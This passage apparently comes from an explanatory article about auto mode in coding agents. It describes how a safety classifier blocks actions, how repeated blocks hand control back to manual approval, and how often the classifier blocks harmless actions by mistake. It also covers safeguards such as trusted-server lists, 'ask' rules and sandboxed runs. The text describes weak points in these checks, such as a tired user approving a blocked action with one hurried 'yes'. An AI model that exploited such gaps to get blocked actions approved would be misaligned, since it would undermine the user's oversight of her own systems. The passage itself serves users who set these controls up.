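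Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks works only if someone is there to answer. If the user has left, her agent stops and waits, as it would without auto mode. If she has just come back, she has to judge an action that the classifier has blocked, in a session she hasn't followed. One hurried "yes" approves the action and turns auto mode back on. She has an advantage over someone answering routine prompts, because she gets few requests and more of them deserve a refusal. Codex ends the turn instead of relying on her, but this leaves the job unfinished.

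Mistaken blocks can also cause this return to manual approval. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it will reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 such actions on average. But these mistakes tend to occur in clusters, because repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The shop owner's agent might be blocked three times while trying to save a copy to her own backup server, which the classifier doesn't recognise, and then wait until morning for her approval. She can prevent this by listing the server as trusted before she goes to bed.

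Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. To be prompted for such commands even in auto mode, a user can add an "ask" rule to the harness. The shop owner could let the agent test the migration overnight on a sandboxed copy of her database, with an automated reviewer handling its requests for access outside the sandbox. In the morning she would check the copied addresses, then approve the change to the live shop when she can watch it.
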